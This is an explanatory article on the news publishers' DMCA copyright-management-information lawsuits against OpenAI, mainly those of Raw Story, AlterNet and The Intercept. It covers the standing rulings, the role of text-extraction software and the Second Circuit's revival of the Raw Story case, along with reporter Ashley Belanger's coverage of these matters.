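# Ashley Belanger and the news publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI beyond the New York Times

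## Belanger's reporting and the law behind the suits

Ashley Belanger reports on technology policy for Ars Technica, a news site founded in 1998 and owned by the magazine company Condé Nast since 2008. Her field includes the lawsuits that news publishers have brought against OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, for training its AI models on their articles. The New York Times filed the best-known of these suits in December 2023. Three online outlets, Raw Story, AlterNet and The Intercept, sued in February 2024, and eight daily papers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, followed that April, according to a chronology in The Intercept (2024). Publishers have since sued other AI companies too. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) records that by November 2026 US newspapers had sued the browser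 maker Brave Software and Canadian publishers had sued the AI developer Anthropic.

Courts have treated the publishers' cases against OpenAI differently. A Manhattan judge dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's suit for lack of standing, but an appeals court revived it on 4 December 2026, as McDermott (2026) reported in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. The Intercept's very similar claim was already moving ahead, while another judge ruled on the Daily News and Tribune papers' claims together with those of the Times. The cases differed partly because some publishers had registered their articles with the US Copyright Office and others had not, which largely determined which law they could sue under.

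### Belanger and her employer

Belanger came to technology from science journalism. According to MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, a page for the 2020 class of its science-writing programme, she is a senior technology reporter at Ars Technica and held a Knight Science Journalism project fellowship in 2020–21. An older biography from her freelance years, Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, lists investigations of how science informs social policy for outlets including Teen Vogue and The Boston Globe. Her subjects included child marriage, nursing homes, prisons and pandemic conditions at Florida's domestic violence centres.

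Other outlets have picked up two pieces of Belanger's work on OpenAI and the press. At the end of May 2024, she and her colleague Benj Edwards reported that staff unions at The Atlantic and Vox Media objected to licensing deals their employers had just signed with OpenAI. Slashdot's *Journalists 'Deeply Troubled' By OpenAI's Content Deals With Vox, The Atlantic* excerpted the passage in which The Atlantic's union complained of a "complete lack of transparency" from management.

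The other piece dates from March 2025. OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to secure AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material, and a court had recently found Ross Intelligence, a legal AI startup, liable for infringing Thomson Reuters' copyright. Belanger wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "looking to Trump to avoid a similar outcome in its lawsuits", a line quoted in CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025). Here she interprets OpenAI's lobbying without saying whether she thinks the publishers should win.

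Ars Technica also covered the April 2025 ruling in the Times and Daily News cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Motion to Dismiss Copyright Claims Rejected by Judge* summarises that coverage at length but names no reporter, so it is not evidence that Belanger wrote the original. It is unconfirmed which of the individual suits she has covered herself. This account of her coverage relies on quotations and summaries in other outlets, not on Ars Technica's own site, and her January 2026 article on ChatGPT logs was not available as a source.

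In August 2024, Condé Nast and OpenAI announced a multiyear licence that lets OpenAI display material from Vogue, The New Yorker, Wired and other Condé Nast titles in its products (Axios, *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast*, 2024). A Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, *Vogue publisher Condé Nast and OpenAI strike multiyear partnership*, added that OpenAI may also use the content to help train its models. Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, told employees in a memo that the aim was to expand the content's reach (reprinted in InPublishing, *Condé Nast announces OpenAI partnership*). The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether the licence is still running at the end of 2026.

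Readers of Ars Technica's coverage may want to know about the deal because it gives the site's parent a commercial tie to a company the site covers. There is no sign that the tie has shaped any article. The deal also has some bearing on the litigation. OpenAI defends its training as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and courts applying that doctrine consider, among other things, harm to the market for the original. Publishers can cite licences like this one, or OpenAI's earlier deals with the Associated Press, Le Monde and the Financial Times, as evidence that a market for training data exists.

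### Infringement suits and the registration problem

The Times and the Alden papers lead with copyright infringement. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles without permission to build its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the text.

An article has copyright protection from the moment its author writes it down, but under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Supreme Court held in Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com (2019) that a pending application is not enough.

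The timing of registration also affects what a publisher can recover. A court can award statutory damages, which fall within a range set by Congress and require no proof of actual loss. Section 412 generally bars these damages and attorney's fees if the owner registered after the infringement began, unless it registered within three months of publication. An online outlet that registered its archive late could still sue, but it would have to prove its losses or OpenAI's profits from the copying. It would be very hard to calculate how much one news story contributed to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

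Print newspapers could get round this cheaply by registering a month of issues for a single fee. Online-only outlets had no equivalent and paid $65 for each article, as Nieman Lab (2024) reported. At that rate, a site that published 30 stories a day would spend more than $700,000 a year. Nieman Lab also reported that the Copyright Office created a bulk option for news websites in the summer of 2024. By then, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet had sued over models that OpenAI had trained even earlier.

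### Suing over missing bylines

The three online outlets hired Loevy + Loevy, a civil rights firm better known for police brutality and wrongful conviction cases. One of its lawyers, Matt Topic, told Nieman Lab that the firm was used to working on contingency, collecting a fee only if the client recovers money, but he would not discuss the terms of these cases. In its announcement, *The Intercept, Raw Story, and AlterNet file federal lawsuits against OpenAI*, the firm presented the suits as a path to compensation for outlets that could not afford to register thousands of works.

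Early coverage obscured how unusual the suits were. Bauder (2024), in the Associated Press story *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*, described a copyright-infringement lawsuit, and Fortune's headline wrongly called it nearly identical to the Times case. *OpenAI sued again, now by The Intercept, Raw Story, AlterNet. (Complaints)* (2024), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed out the same day that there were two complaints and that neither alleged infringement. Both relied entirely on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that, among other things, protects the information attached to a work. The blogger found this very surprising. The closest precedent was Doe v. GitHub, a suit by programmers over an AI coding tool, and a court had recently thrown out most of their claims.

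The statute protects copyright management information, or CMI, which for a news story includes the headline, the author's name, the copyright owner's name and the terms of use. According to the law firm Steptoe, the outlets allege that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on articles with this information intact but chose to remove it. The outlets say that in doing so, OpenAI trained the chatbot "not to acknowledge or respect copyright".

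Two parts of section 1202 matter here, and the wording of each is exacting:

- **Section 1202(b)(1), removal.** The publisher must show that the article carried CMI and that the defendant intentionally removed or altered it without authority. It must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.
- **Section 1202(b)(3), distribution.** The publisher must show that the defendant distributed the work or copies of it while actually knowing that someone had removed or altered the CMI without authority. The same further requirement about infringement applies, this time to the distribution.

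Plaintiffs can sue under either provision without first registering their copyrights, because section 411(a) requires registration only for infringement actions, and a CMI claim is a separate kind of action.

Mango v. BuzzFeed (2020) shows how the distribution rule works. A BuzzFeed reporter used a photograph from the New York Post and credited it to a law firm instead of the photographer, Gregory Mango. The trial court awarded Mango $3,750 for infringement and $5,000 under the DMCA. BuzzFeed argued on appeal that it had no reason to expect anyone else to infringe. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that it was enough for BuzzFeed to know that the false credit would conceal its own infringement. That reading helps publishers, who can argue that a training set without bylines hides OpenAI's own copying.

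The removal rule applies more naturally to an AI developer than the distribution rule does. If the developer's engineers run web pages through software that keeps an article's text but discards the byline and copyright notice, the removal happens inside the company. Distribution requires the stripped copies to reach someone outside it, either a business partner or, on a more contested theory, users who receive them through the chatbot's answers.

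Fair use may also defeat a publisher's DMCA claim. If training on an article is lawful, removing the byline arguably conceals no infringement. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that reasoning in June 2025 in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by book authors. After finding Meta's training to be fair use on the record before him, he rejected the authors' CMI claim for that reason. The ruling does not bind courts in New York, but OpenAI could make the same argument there.

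The money explains much of the appeal. Under section 1203 of the DMCA, a successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of section 1202. Suppose that a publisher proves that OpenAI removed the CMI from 1,000 articles, and that the court counts one violation per article:

- minimum: 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million
- maximum: 1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million

The outlets asked for at least $2,500 for each use of a story, according to Bauder. Statutory damages for infringing 1,000 separately registered articles would range from $750 to $30,000 each, or $750,000 to $30 million in total. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum would be $150,000 per work. The DMCA minimum is therefore more than three times the minimum for infringement, and a plaintiff can claim it without paying registration fees.

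How to count violations is open to argument. A publisher might say that OpenAI violated the statute again each time it prepared the same article for a new model. Defendants could cite McClatchey v. Associated Press (2007), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania treated the agency's transmission of one photograph to more than a thousand subscribers as a single violation because the agency had acted once.

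### Standing and the TransUnion test

To collect any of these damages, a publisher must first show that a federal court can hear its claim. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring a plaintiff to have standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Congress can make conduct illegal and set damages for it, as it did in section 1203, but a person whom the conduct did not harm still cannot collect.

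It is harder to say whether a missing byline in a database is a concrete injury than it is for a broken leg or a lost contract. The leading case on such intangible harms is TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), which concerned credit reports. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a service that flagged consumers whose first and last names matched a name on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, without checking anything else. Sergio Ramirez learned of the alert on his file when a car dealer refused to sell him a car, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of alert.

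The Supreme Court split the class by five votes to four. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had standing. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the alert because it had stayed in TransUnion's own files during the period at issue, even though the company had broken the same statutory duty to them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the alleged harm must have a "close relationship", though not an exact match, to one that American courts have traditionally recognised as a basis for a lawsuit. Telling a third party that someone may be a terrorist is close to defamation, but keeping the statement in a file is not, and Kavanaugh compared it to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the reports out later could at most support an order to stop it and did not by itself justify damages.

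Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, thought the history showed the opposite of this. In his view, courts had long let people sue over the violation of a right that belonged to them personally without proving any further harm, and Congress could create new rights of that kind.

Under the majority's test, the outcome of a CMI claim depends heavily on which traditional harm a judge compares it to. A publisher can point to copyright infringement, because owners have always been able to sue over unauthorised copying without showing that the copier published anything, and Congress wrote section 1202 to protect the same owners. On that comparison, stripping the byline from an article while adding it to a training set is enough of an injury. A defendant can answer that section 1202 does not prohibit copying, and that a stripped article nobody outside the company sees is much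 more like the letter in the drawer. On this view, the closer comparison is passing off someone's work as one's own, and there is no injury until ChatGPT gives a user the publisher's text without credit.

The Times and the Alden papers could largely avoid this argument because their infringement claims rest on an injury that courts already recognise. Raw Story, AlterNet and The Intercept had no infringement claims to rely on.

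## Raw Story and AlterNet: dismissed for lack of standing, then revived

### A single claim

Raw Story and AlterNet filed one of the narrowest suits that news publishers have brought against OpenAI. Their complaint of 28 February 2024 made one claim, that OpenAI had removed copyright management information (CMI) in violation of section 1202(b)(1). Unlike the other plaintiffs with DMCA claims, the outlets did not sue OpenAI's partner Microsoft or bring a distribution claim under section 1202(b)(3), according to Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media's later *Notice of Motion* (2025).

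The two sites had published more than 400,000 articles between them. They alleged that thousands of these were in the text collections OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, without the author's name, the title or the copyright information. Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling on the complaint, *Decision and Order*, listed three such collections: WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl. OpenAI built WebText from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Common Crawl is a public archive of a large part of the web.

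The evidence for this was indirect at first, because OpenAI had not published its training sets. The outlets pointed out that ChatGPT generally answered questions without naming an author or a source, and reasoned that a chatbot trained on articles without bylines would not learn to provide them. That inference is weak on its own, since a chatbot might leave out bylines for other reasons. The outlets got better evidence when McMahon let the parties exchange documents while she considered the motion to dismiss, and OpenAI gave them copies of their articles as they appeared in the training sets. By January 2025 the outlets were referring to tens of thousands of articles.

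Raw Story and AlterNet had no example of ChatGPT giving a user one of their stories. Instead, they cited third-party figures on how often an earlier version had produced plagiarised text, and argued that the current version was likely to do the same. They asked for damages and an order making OpenAI delete the stripped copies.

### McMahon's dismissal

OpenAI asked McMahon to dismiss the case, arguing that the outlets lacked standing and had not stated a valid claim under the DMCA. On 7 November 2024, she ruled only on standing. A plaintiff must show standing for each remedy, so she considered damages and the injunction separately.

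To claim damages, the outlets needed an injury closely related to one that courts have traditionally recognised, as TransUnion requires. They chose interference with property. They argued that copyright lets an owner decide who may copy or adapt a work, and that section 1202 similarly lets the owner decide how later versions may differ from the published one. Since courts treat interference with property as an injury in itself, they argued that removing the CMI was enough of an injury.

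McMahon disagreed that section 1202 gives owners that kind of control. OpenAI could copy a whole article, or write a new work based on it, without violating section 1202 if it kept the CMI intact. Other parts of the Copyright Act restrict copying, but the outlets had not sued under them. She added that Congress had passed the provision to prevent "fraud and misinformation" in online commerce and to comply with two international treaties, not to protect property.

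She also relied on the outlets' failure to allege that anyone outside OpenAI had received a stripped article. She was not convinced that the law had ever treated removing a name from a copy that was never shared as an injury. The outlets also had not described any actual harm from having such copies in the training sets. In her view, they were repeating Justice Thomas's argument in his TransUnion dissent that breaching a duty owed to a particular person is injury enough, which the majority had rejected.

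Section 1202 and the ban on copying are different rules, but TransUnion requires only that the injuries be closely related, so the property point is less decisive than it looks. Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court later found the injuries close enough in The Intercept's case, as Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) explains.

The request for an injunction failed for a different reason. OpenAI conceded that if ChatGPT showed users the outlets' articles without credit, the harm would resemble several that courts already recognise, such as "reverse passing off", or presenting someone else's work as one's own. The outlets therefore only had to show a substantial risk that this would happen. McMahon thought the risk was remote because ChatGPT had trained on a vast amount of material from many sources, so it was unlikely to plagiarise any one outlet's article. She also reasoned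 that copyright does not cover the facts in a news story. The plagiarism figures described an older version of the chatbot.

The size of the training data is only a rough guide to that risk. Language models are much more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in the data, and websites often republish each other's news stories. But the outlets had given her no figures for the current version and no example involving their own work.

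McMahon thought the outlets' true grievance, and what was "really at stake", was that OpenAI had used their articles to develop ChatGPT without paying for them. They had more or less said so themselves when they complained that OpenAI had bought licences from other publishers and offered them nothing. She held that unpaid use is not the harm Congress addressed in section 1202, whether or not it counts as an injury for standing. She left open whether some other law covered it. The obvious candidate was copyright infringement, but the outlets could not sue for that without registering their articles.

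According to Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, the Raw Story case was the first time a court had dismissed a CMI claim for lack of standing.

The outlets had asked for permission to amend their complaint if they lost. McMahon refused for the time being, because she could not judge an amendment she had not seen. They could try again by filing the proposed text and explaining why the amendment would not be futile. She was sceptical that they could show an injury but was willing to consider a new version "at least as to injunctive relief", which gave them little encouragement on damages.

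### A second theory of injury

The outlets filed their proposed amendment two weeks later. Its allegations about CMI removal were essentially the same as those their lawyers had written for the Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit that publishes Mother Jones. The main change was that the outlets now based their claim of injury on how OpenAI had removed the CMI.

A saved web page usually contains menus, advertisements, a copyright notice, a headline and a byline as well as the body of the article. A text extractor is a program that finds the body and writes it out on its own. OpenAI has said that it used two such programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to build WebText. The outlets argued that by extracting the text, OpenAI had not only deleted their bylines but also made new copies of the articles, and that making those copies without permission was "prima facie" infringement, meaning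 infringement unless OpenAI could establish a defence such as fair use.

Their original argument would have given standing to every owner whose CMI a defendant removed, but this one covered only owners whose CMI the defendant removed by an act of copying. Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2025) argued that those owners had suffered an injury closely analogous to the one courts have historically recognised in infringement cases, because "their copyright has literally been infringed". OpenAI pointed out that the outlets had not registered their articles and had not sued for infringement. The outlets answered that their copyrights existed without registration, and that they were using infringement to prove their injury while their legal claim remained the removal of CMI.

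They also compared their injury to unjust enrichment, a traditional ground for making a defendant hand over profits that rightly belong to someone else. Their best precedent was Packer v. Raging Capital (2024), in which the Second Circuit allowed a shareholder of 1-800-Flowers to sue on the company's behalf for an investment fund's short-term trading profits. The outlets read it to mean that a defendant's unlawful gain can support standing even if the plaintiff lost no money.

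If both theories failed, Raw Story and AlterNet wanted OpenAI to disclose whether ChatGPT had ever given their articles to users. They had produced no examples themselves, which they blamed on recent changes to the chatbot. They argued that older conversations might show what earlier versions had done.

McMahon refused the amendment on 3 April 2025. She held again that removal without dissemination was not a concrete injury and that infringement was not closely comparable. She rejected the unjust enrichment theory because the outlets had not explained how OpenAI's profits came from them or would otherwise have gone to them. According to the outlets, she did not discuss Packer.

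On the same day, a panel of federal judges combined the copyright cases against OpenAI into a multidistrict litigation, which brings related suits before one judge, in this case Sidney Stein, for pretrial proceedings. A day later, in an opinion of the Southern District of New York (2025), Stein found that other news publishers did have standing to bring DMCA claims. Raw Story and AlterNet were now the only plaintiffs in the combined litigation whose removal claims had failed on standing, and on 18 April they asked Stein to reconsider.

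OpenAI had asked for the cases to be combined partly because McMahon and Rakoff had disagreed about "two near-identical complaints brought by the same counsel". Raw Story and AlterNet had opposed the request and denied that the rulings directly conflicted. After Rakoff published his full reasoning, they changed their position and argued that Stein should give OpenAI the consistency it had asked for. They cited a 2013 appeal in the September 11 litigation, in which the Second Circuit reopened a dismissal because similar plaintiffs had received opposite results. They also warned that if they had to appeal and won, OpenAI might have to repeat much of the exchange of evidence.

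Stein denied the motion on 18 June 2025. He held that the inconsistency was not the "extraordinary circumstance" needed to reopen a final order like McMahon's, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re* (2025). Law360 reported him saying that the outlets could appeal instead. His decision therefore did not depend on whether McMahon had been right about standing.

### The appeal

The outlets appealed in July 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's docket page, they asked the Second Circuit whether they had alleged an injury that gave them standing and, if not, whether they could obtain evidence about what ChatGPT had shown users.

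OpenAI developed McMahon's point about property in its *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025), filed that November. It argued that an owner can sue over infringement without proving further harm because copyright is a property right. Section 1202 creates no property right in CMI, OpenAI said, so removing CMI does not cause the same injury.

OpenAI's best argument was about causation. Even if copying the articles had injured the outlets, they could sue over the removal of CMI only if the removal had caused that injury. OpenAI argued that, by the outlets' own account, it had removed the CMI after copying the articles, so the removal could not have caused that copying. It also argued that the removal had not caused any later copying.

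This works well if OpenAI downloads a page and then deletes the byline from the saved file, because the only copying is over before the deletion begins. The outlets described a different process, in which the extractor reads the saved page and writes a second, stripped version, so that a single operation removes the CMI and copies the article. They had based their proposed amendment on this theory, and they relied on it again when the Second Circuit heard the appeal on 18 March 2026, according to Zoppo in *OpenAI Goes Before Another Appeals Court to Fight Copyright Info Removal Allegations*.

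Judges Richard Wesley, Dennis Jacobs and Eunice Lee heard the appeal. One judge expressed surprise that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether its system had duplicated the articles while removing the CMI (Keller, 2026, *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*). Wesley and Jacobs questioned OpenAI very sceptically about its claim that the outlets had alleged no injury, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The judges seemed persuaded by the narrower theory about copying and unlikely to decide whether removal alone is an injury, according to Whitford (2026) in *US appeals court considers link between stripping, copying in AI training*.

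### The Second Circuit's ruling

The case largely came out that way. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit vacated McMahon's judgment and directed the district court to let the outlets amend their complaint. According to Raw Story (2026), the winning side's own account of the ruling, the court agreed that text extraction, as the outlets described it, involved unauthorised reproduction of their articles, which courts have traditionally recognised as infringement.

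*US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the vote was 2–1, with Wesley writing for the majority and Jacobs dissenting. Lee must therefore have sided with Wesley. Raw Story's announcement did not mention the vote or the dissent, so those details come only from Faisal's report.

Because the outlets alleged copying, they did not have to show dissemination. Defamation, the comparison in TransUnion, requires someone else to receive the statement, but infringement does not. Someone who photocopies a whole novel without permission may have infringed the author's copyright even if nobody reads the copy. If OpenAI made unauthorised copies while it removed the CMI, the outlets suffered that kind of injury whether or not ChatGPT showed their articles to anyone.

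Jacobs objected that the outlets would have suffered the same alleged harm if the CMI had stayed attached. An extractor that kept the byline would still have copied the article, and OpenAI would not have violated section 1202 by using it. Jacobs's objection resembles OpenAI's causation argument but is harder to answer because it does not depend on the order of events. On Jacobs's view, the outlets' injury comes from one wrong and their legal claim from another. McMahon similarly suspected that they were really suing over unpaid use. The majority's result is easier to defend if causation depends on what OpenAI actually did, because the outlets allege that a single operation both removed their CMI and copied their work.

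Faisal reported that the majority left "for another day" whether removing CMI is an injury on its own. The Second Circuit has therefore not resolved McMahon and Rakoff's disagreement on that point. A publisher that cannot show that the defendant copied its articles while removing the CMI may have to argue that question again.

The court also did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. At this stage judges assume the alleged facts are true, and OpenAI accepted the outlets' allegations only for the appeal. Back in the district court, OpenAI can dispute how its extraction software worked and whether it made the copies the outlets describe.

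The outlets will also have to prove that OpenAI removed the CMI intentionally and had reason to know that this would assist or conceal infringement. McMahon did not decide either question. The outlets argue that removing bylines from the training data conceals infringement, because readers could tell that OpenAI had copied an article if ChatGPT reproduced it with its byline. OpenAI answered in the district court that removing CMI cannot conceal a dataset that the public never sees. It could also raise the fair use argument that defeated the CMI claim in Kadrey v. Meta.

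## The Intercept: a similar claim allowed to proceed

The Intercept sued on the same day as Raw Story and AlterNet, through the same law firm and in much of the same language, but it named Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The Intercept's *Complaint* (2024) had four counts, two against each company, for removing CMI from The Intercept's articles and for distributing the stripped copies. The distribution counts concerned stripped articles that the two companies allegedly passed to each other while developing ChatGPT, not ChatGPT's answers to users.

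The Intercept's original complaint gave little detail about how this had happened and did not identify the software OpenAI had used. Outside researchers had built approximations of OpenAI's training sets from public descriptions, and The Intercept said that thousands of its articles appeared in those approximations without bylines or copyright notices. In April 2024 both companies asked Judge Jed Rakoff to dismiss the case, arguing that The Intercept had suffered no concrete injury and had not stated a valid claim. Rakoff heard arguments on 3 June and, a few days later, let The Intercept amend its complaint to fix a "seeming lack of specificity".

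### What the amended complaint added

The Intercept filed its new version on 21 June 2024, and Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media later attached it to a brief in their own case. It put numbers to the claim that OpenAI had trained on The Intercept's work:

| Collection | Who made it | Web addresses from The Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI | 6,484 |
| OpenWebText | Academics recreating WebText | 5,026 |
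| C4, recreated | The Allen Institute for AI, following Google's instructions | 2,753 |

The WebText figure is the strongest evidence because it comes from OpenAI's own list of the 1,000 websites that appeared most often in WebText. The C4 figure is weaker because Google made C4 for its own models by filtering Common Crawl, and The Intercept only inferred that OpenAI had filtered the same archive in a similar way.

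Unlike Raw Story and AlterNet, The Intercept also had three examples of ChatGPT reproducing parts of its articles. They were not easy to get. When The Intercept tried the method that the Daily News papers had used to produce such examples, ChatGPT once refused to supply copyrighted content. The Intercept took the refusal as a sign that OpenAI had recently changed the chatbot and that earlier versions had reproduced articles more freely.

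### One article through the extractor

The most important addition was an account of how OpenAI had removed the CMI, using the text extractors Dragnet and Newspaper. According to the amended complaint, a typical Intercept story would have reached WebText like this:

1. A Reddit user links to the story, and the post earns at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. That qualifies the link for WebText.
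2. OpenAI downloads the page and saves it. The saved file contains the headline, byline and body of the story, along with a footer that holds the copyright notice and terms of use.
3. Dragnet separates the main text from the rest of the page. It does this by dividing the page into blocks and judging each one by features such as how much of it is ordinary text and how much is links.
4. Dragnet writes out the blocks it has kept as a new copy, without the headline, byline or footer.
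5. OpenAI adds the new copy to the training set.

The second step is partly guesswork. The Intercept reasoned that OpenAI would have saved the pages because that is cheaper than downloading them all again if something goes wrong.

The lawyers' data scientist ran Dragnet on three Intercept stories listed in OpenWebText. The text came out almost unchanged, apart from details such as an extra space or a missing photo description, but the author, title, copyright notice and terms of use were gone.

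Unlike Dragnet, Newspaper can save the title and the authors' names separately from the text, so a user can keep them or leave them out. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had left them out to match Dragnet's output. The Intercept's data scientist tested Newspaper on that assumption, so the test shows what would have happened if OpenAI had left them out, but doesn't show that it did.

The claim about Dragnet may also have been too broad. The Intercept alleged in June 2024 that the program could not extract authors or titles. By November, in a new complaint for Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media, the same lawyers alleged only that its makers had designed it not to extract them. The lawyers had since run the program on more articles and found that every copy had lost its copyright notice but only "most" had lost the author and title. If its case reaches trial, The Intercept may therefore have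 to show article by article what OpenAI removed.

### Rakoff's order and Microsoft's exit

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after McMahon dismissed Raw Story's case, Rakoff issued a two-page order without giving his reasons. He dismissed both claims against Microsoft and the distribution claim against OpenAI, all "with prejudice", meaning The Intercept could not plead them again. He let the removal claim against OpenAI go ahead.

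He gave his reasons on 20 February 2025 in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* The complaint's specific allegations all concerned OpenAI. The Intercept had supported its claim against Microsoft by citing the company's investment of billions of dollars, the data centre it had provided for training ChatGPT, and a remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. When asked in 2023 about OpenAI possibly disappearing, Nadella had said that Microsoft could carry on alone because "we have the data, we have everything".

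Rakoff read the whole interview and thought Nadella was more plausibly talking about Microsoft's contractual rights and abilities than about holding The Intercept's articles. None of the evidence suggested that Microsoft had removed any bylines.

The distribution claims failed for a similar reason. A business partnership and a shared data centre did not show that the companies had exchanged training sets, let alone sets containing The Intercept's stories. Because The Intercept based these claims on transfers between the two companies, Rakoff did not have to decide whether reproducing an article for a ChatGPT user counts as distributing it.

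### CMI as a property right

To decide whether The Intercept had standing, Rakoff compared CMI removal with copyright infringement. He wrote that authors could sue over copying before the Constitution, and that Congress passed the first federal Copyright Act in 1790. Early copyright suits protected an author's property in the work.

Section 1202 dates only from 1998, but Rakoff did not think that mattered. Congress has repeatedly expanded copyright owners' rights. It extended copyright to musical compositions in 1831, and in 1870 it let authors control works derived from their own. In Rakoff's view, the ban on removing CMI "adds another stick to the bundle" of an author's rights, so a company that violates it injures the author's property much as an infringer does.

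He also argued that the two injuries matter for the same reason. Copyright encourages people to create by protecting what they make. Section 1202 covers only removals linked to infringement, and more infringement gives publishers less reason to produce new articles.

Rakoff thought the defendants' best reply was that The Intercept's real loss was credit for its work, a different kind of harm. Many European countries give authors "moral rights", including a right to be named, but American law has traditionally rejected them. If a missing byline is an injury to moral rights, it has no traditional counterpart in American law and the claim fails. Rakoff accepted some resemblance but held that it did not matter, because an injury can resemble two things at once and TransUnion requires a close relationship to only one recognised harm.

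### The copy nobody sees

OpenAI also objected that a stripped article does no harm while it stays inside the company. OpenAI (2024) made a similar argument in a brief against the Center for Investigative Reporting that September, relying on TransUnion to argue that articles missing some information in "an internal dataset" injure no one.

Rakoff answered that TransUnion concerned an analogy to defamation, and that an injury to property does not depend on anyone else seeing the copy. This is a good answer, but it assumes that removing a byline is an injury to property, which McMahon rejected.

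An example in one of Rakoff's footnotes shows the difficulty. He compared a reader who downloads an article and deletes the CMI to make it easier to read with a copywriting firm that removes the CMI from other publications' articles and passes them off to clients as its own. He wrote that probably only the firm would have reason to expect infringement, which the law requires for liability.

That settles who is liable but leaves the injury unclear. If deleting CMI is an injury in itself, the reader has injured the publisher too, which is hard to believe. Rakoff could reply that the publisher has no right against harmless deletions, but then the injury seems to be a greater risk of infringement, which is not enough for damages under TransUnion. Rakoff's argument about incentives has the same weakness, and he conceded that The Intercept would not always feel this harm directly.

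The Intercept may not need to solve this problem. It alleged that OpenAI infringed its copyright by downloading the articles and that Dragnet then made further copies without the CMI. The Second Circuit accepted a very similar account of copying as a concrete injury when it revived Raw Story's case in December 2026. The Intercept can probably rely on that ruling even if a higher court rejects Rakoff's broader view.

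### What OpenAI intended and knew

After finding standing, Rakoff considered whether The Intercept had stated a valid claim. He readily found the allegation that OpenAI removed the CMI intentionally sufficient, because OpenAI had used software that was publicly known to discard it and its engineers would have understood this. Much of the rest was inference, but Rakoff did not expect more from a publisher that had no access to the training sets. OpenAI can still argue at trial that it wanted clean text and that losing the bylines was a side effect.

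He found it harder to decide whether OpenAI had reason to know that the removal would assist or conceal infringement. He drew on Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018), in which a federal appeals court in California ruled against photographers whose pictures had lost their embedded credits in property-listing software. That court required plaintiffs to give some reason to think that infringement is likely to follow from the removal, beyond the general possibility that someone might infringe.

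The Intercept first argued that OpenAI was hiding its own infringement. Rakoff could not see how removing bylines from a database the public never sees would conceal anything. OpenAI's point about unpublished copies had failed as a challenge to standing, but it succeeded against this argument.

The Intercept also argued that OpenAI had made it easier for ChatGPT's users to infringe. A chatbot trained on articles without bylines will tend to reproduce them without bylines, and a user who does not know that a passage belongs to The Intercept is more likely to republish it. Rakoff found this plausible, citing the three reproduced passages and OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT as a tool for writing things other people will read. He also noted that OpenAI had promised to cover the legal costs of commercial customers sued for copyright infringement, which suggested that it expected some of them to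 infringe.

This evidence was enough to survive a motion to dismiss but would be weak at trial. A promise to cover legal costs may only be a way to reassure nervous customers. OpenAI called the three passages trivial and the prompts that produced them highly contrived. Rakoff replied that The Intercept had offered the passages only to show that ChatGPT could still reproduce its work, not as typical conversations. But the prompts may matter more later in the case, because someone who has to describe or quote an article in detail to get the rest of it probably already knows where it came from, so a missing byline would make little difference. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had kept the chat records of ordinary users, and examples from those records would be stronger evidence.

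The three-year limit on copyright claims is another difficulty. OpenAI said that the training sets described in the complaint were at least five years old, and that its researchers built WebText and WebText2 in 2019 and 2020, more than three years before The Intercept sued. Rakoff declined to dismiss the case on this ground because The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had kept using the same or similar methods. But The Intercept based that allegation mainly on the fact that OpenAI had never announced a change. The removals The Intercept can document best are therefore the ones most likely to be too old to sue over, unless it can show that it could not reasonably have discovered them sooner.

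After its suit joined the multidistrict litigation, The Intercept tried to strengthen this part of its case. Its second amended complaint, filed on 18 April 2025, added allegations of continuing violations and of ChatGPT producing abridged versions of The Intercept's articles, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. MLex's *Intercept files second amended DMCA complaint against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2025) noted that the complaint also repeated the dismissed claims against Microsoft to preserve them for a possible appeal.

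### Different complaints or different law?

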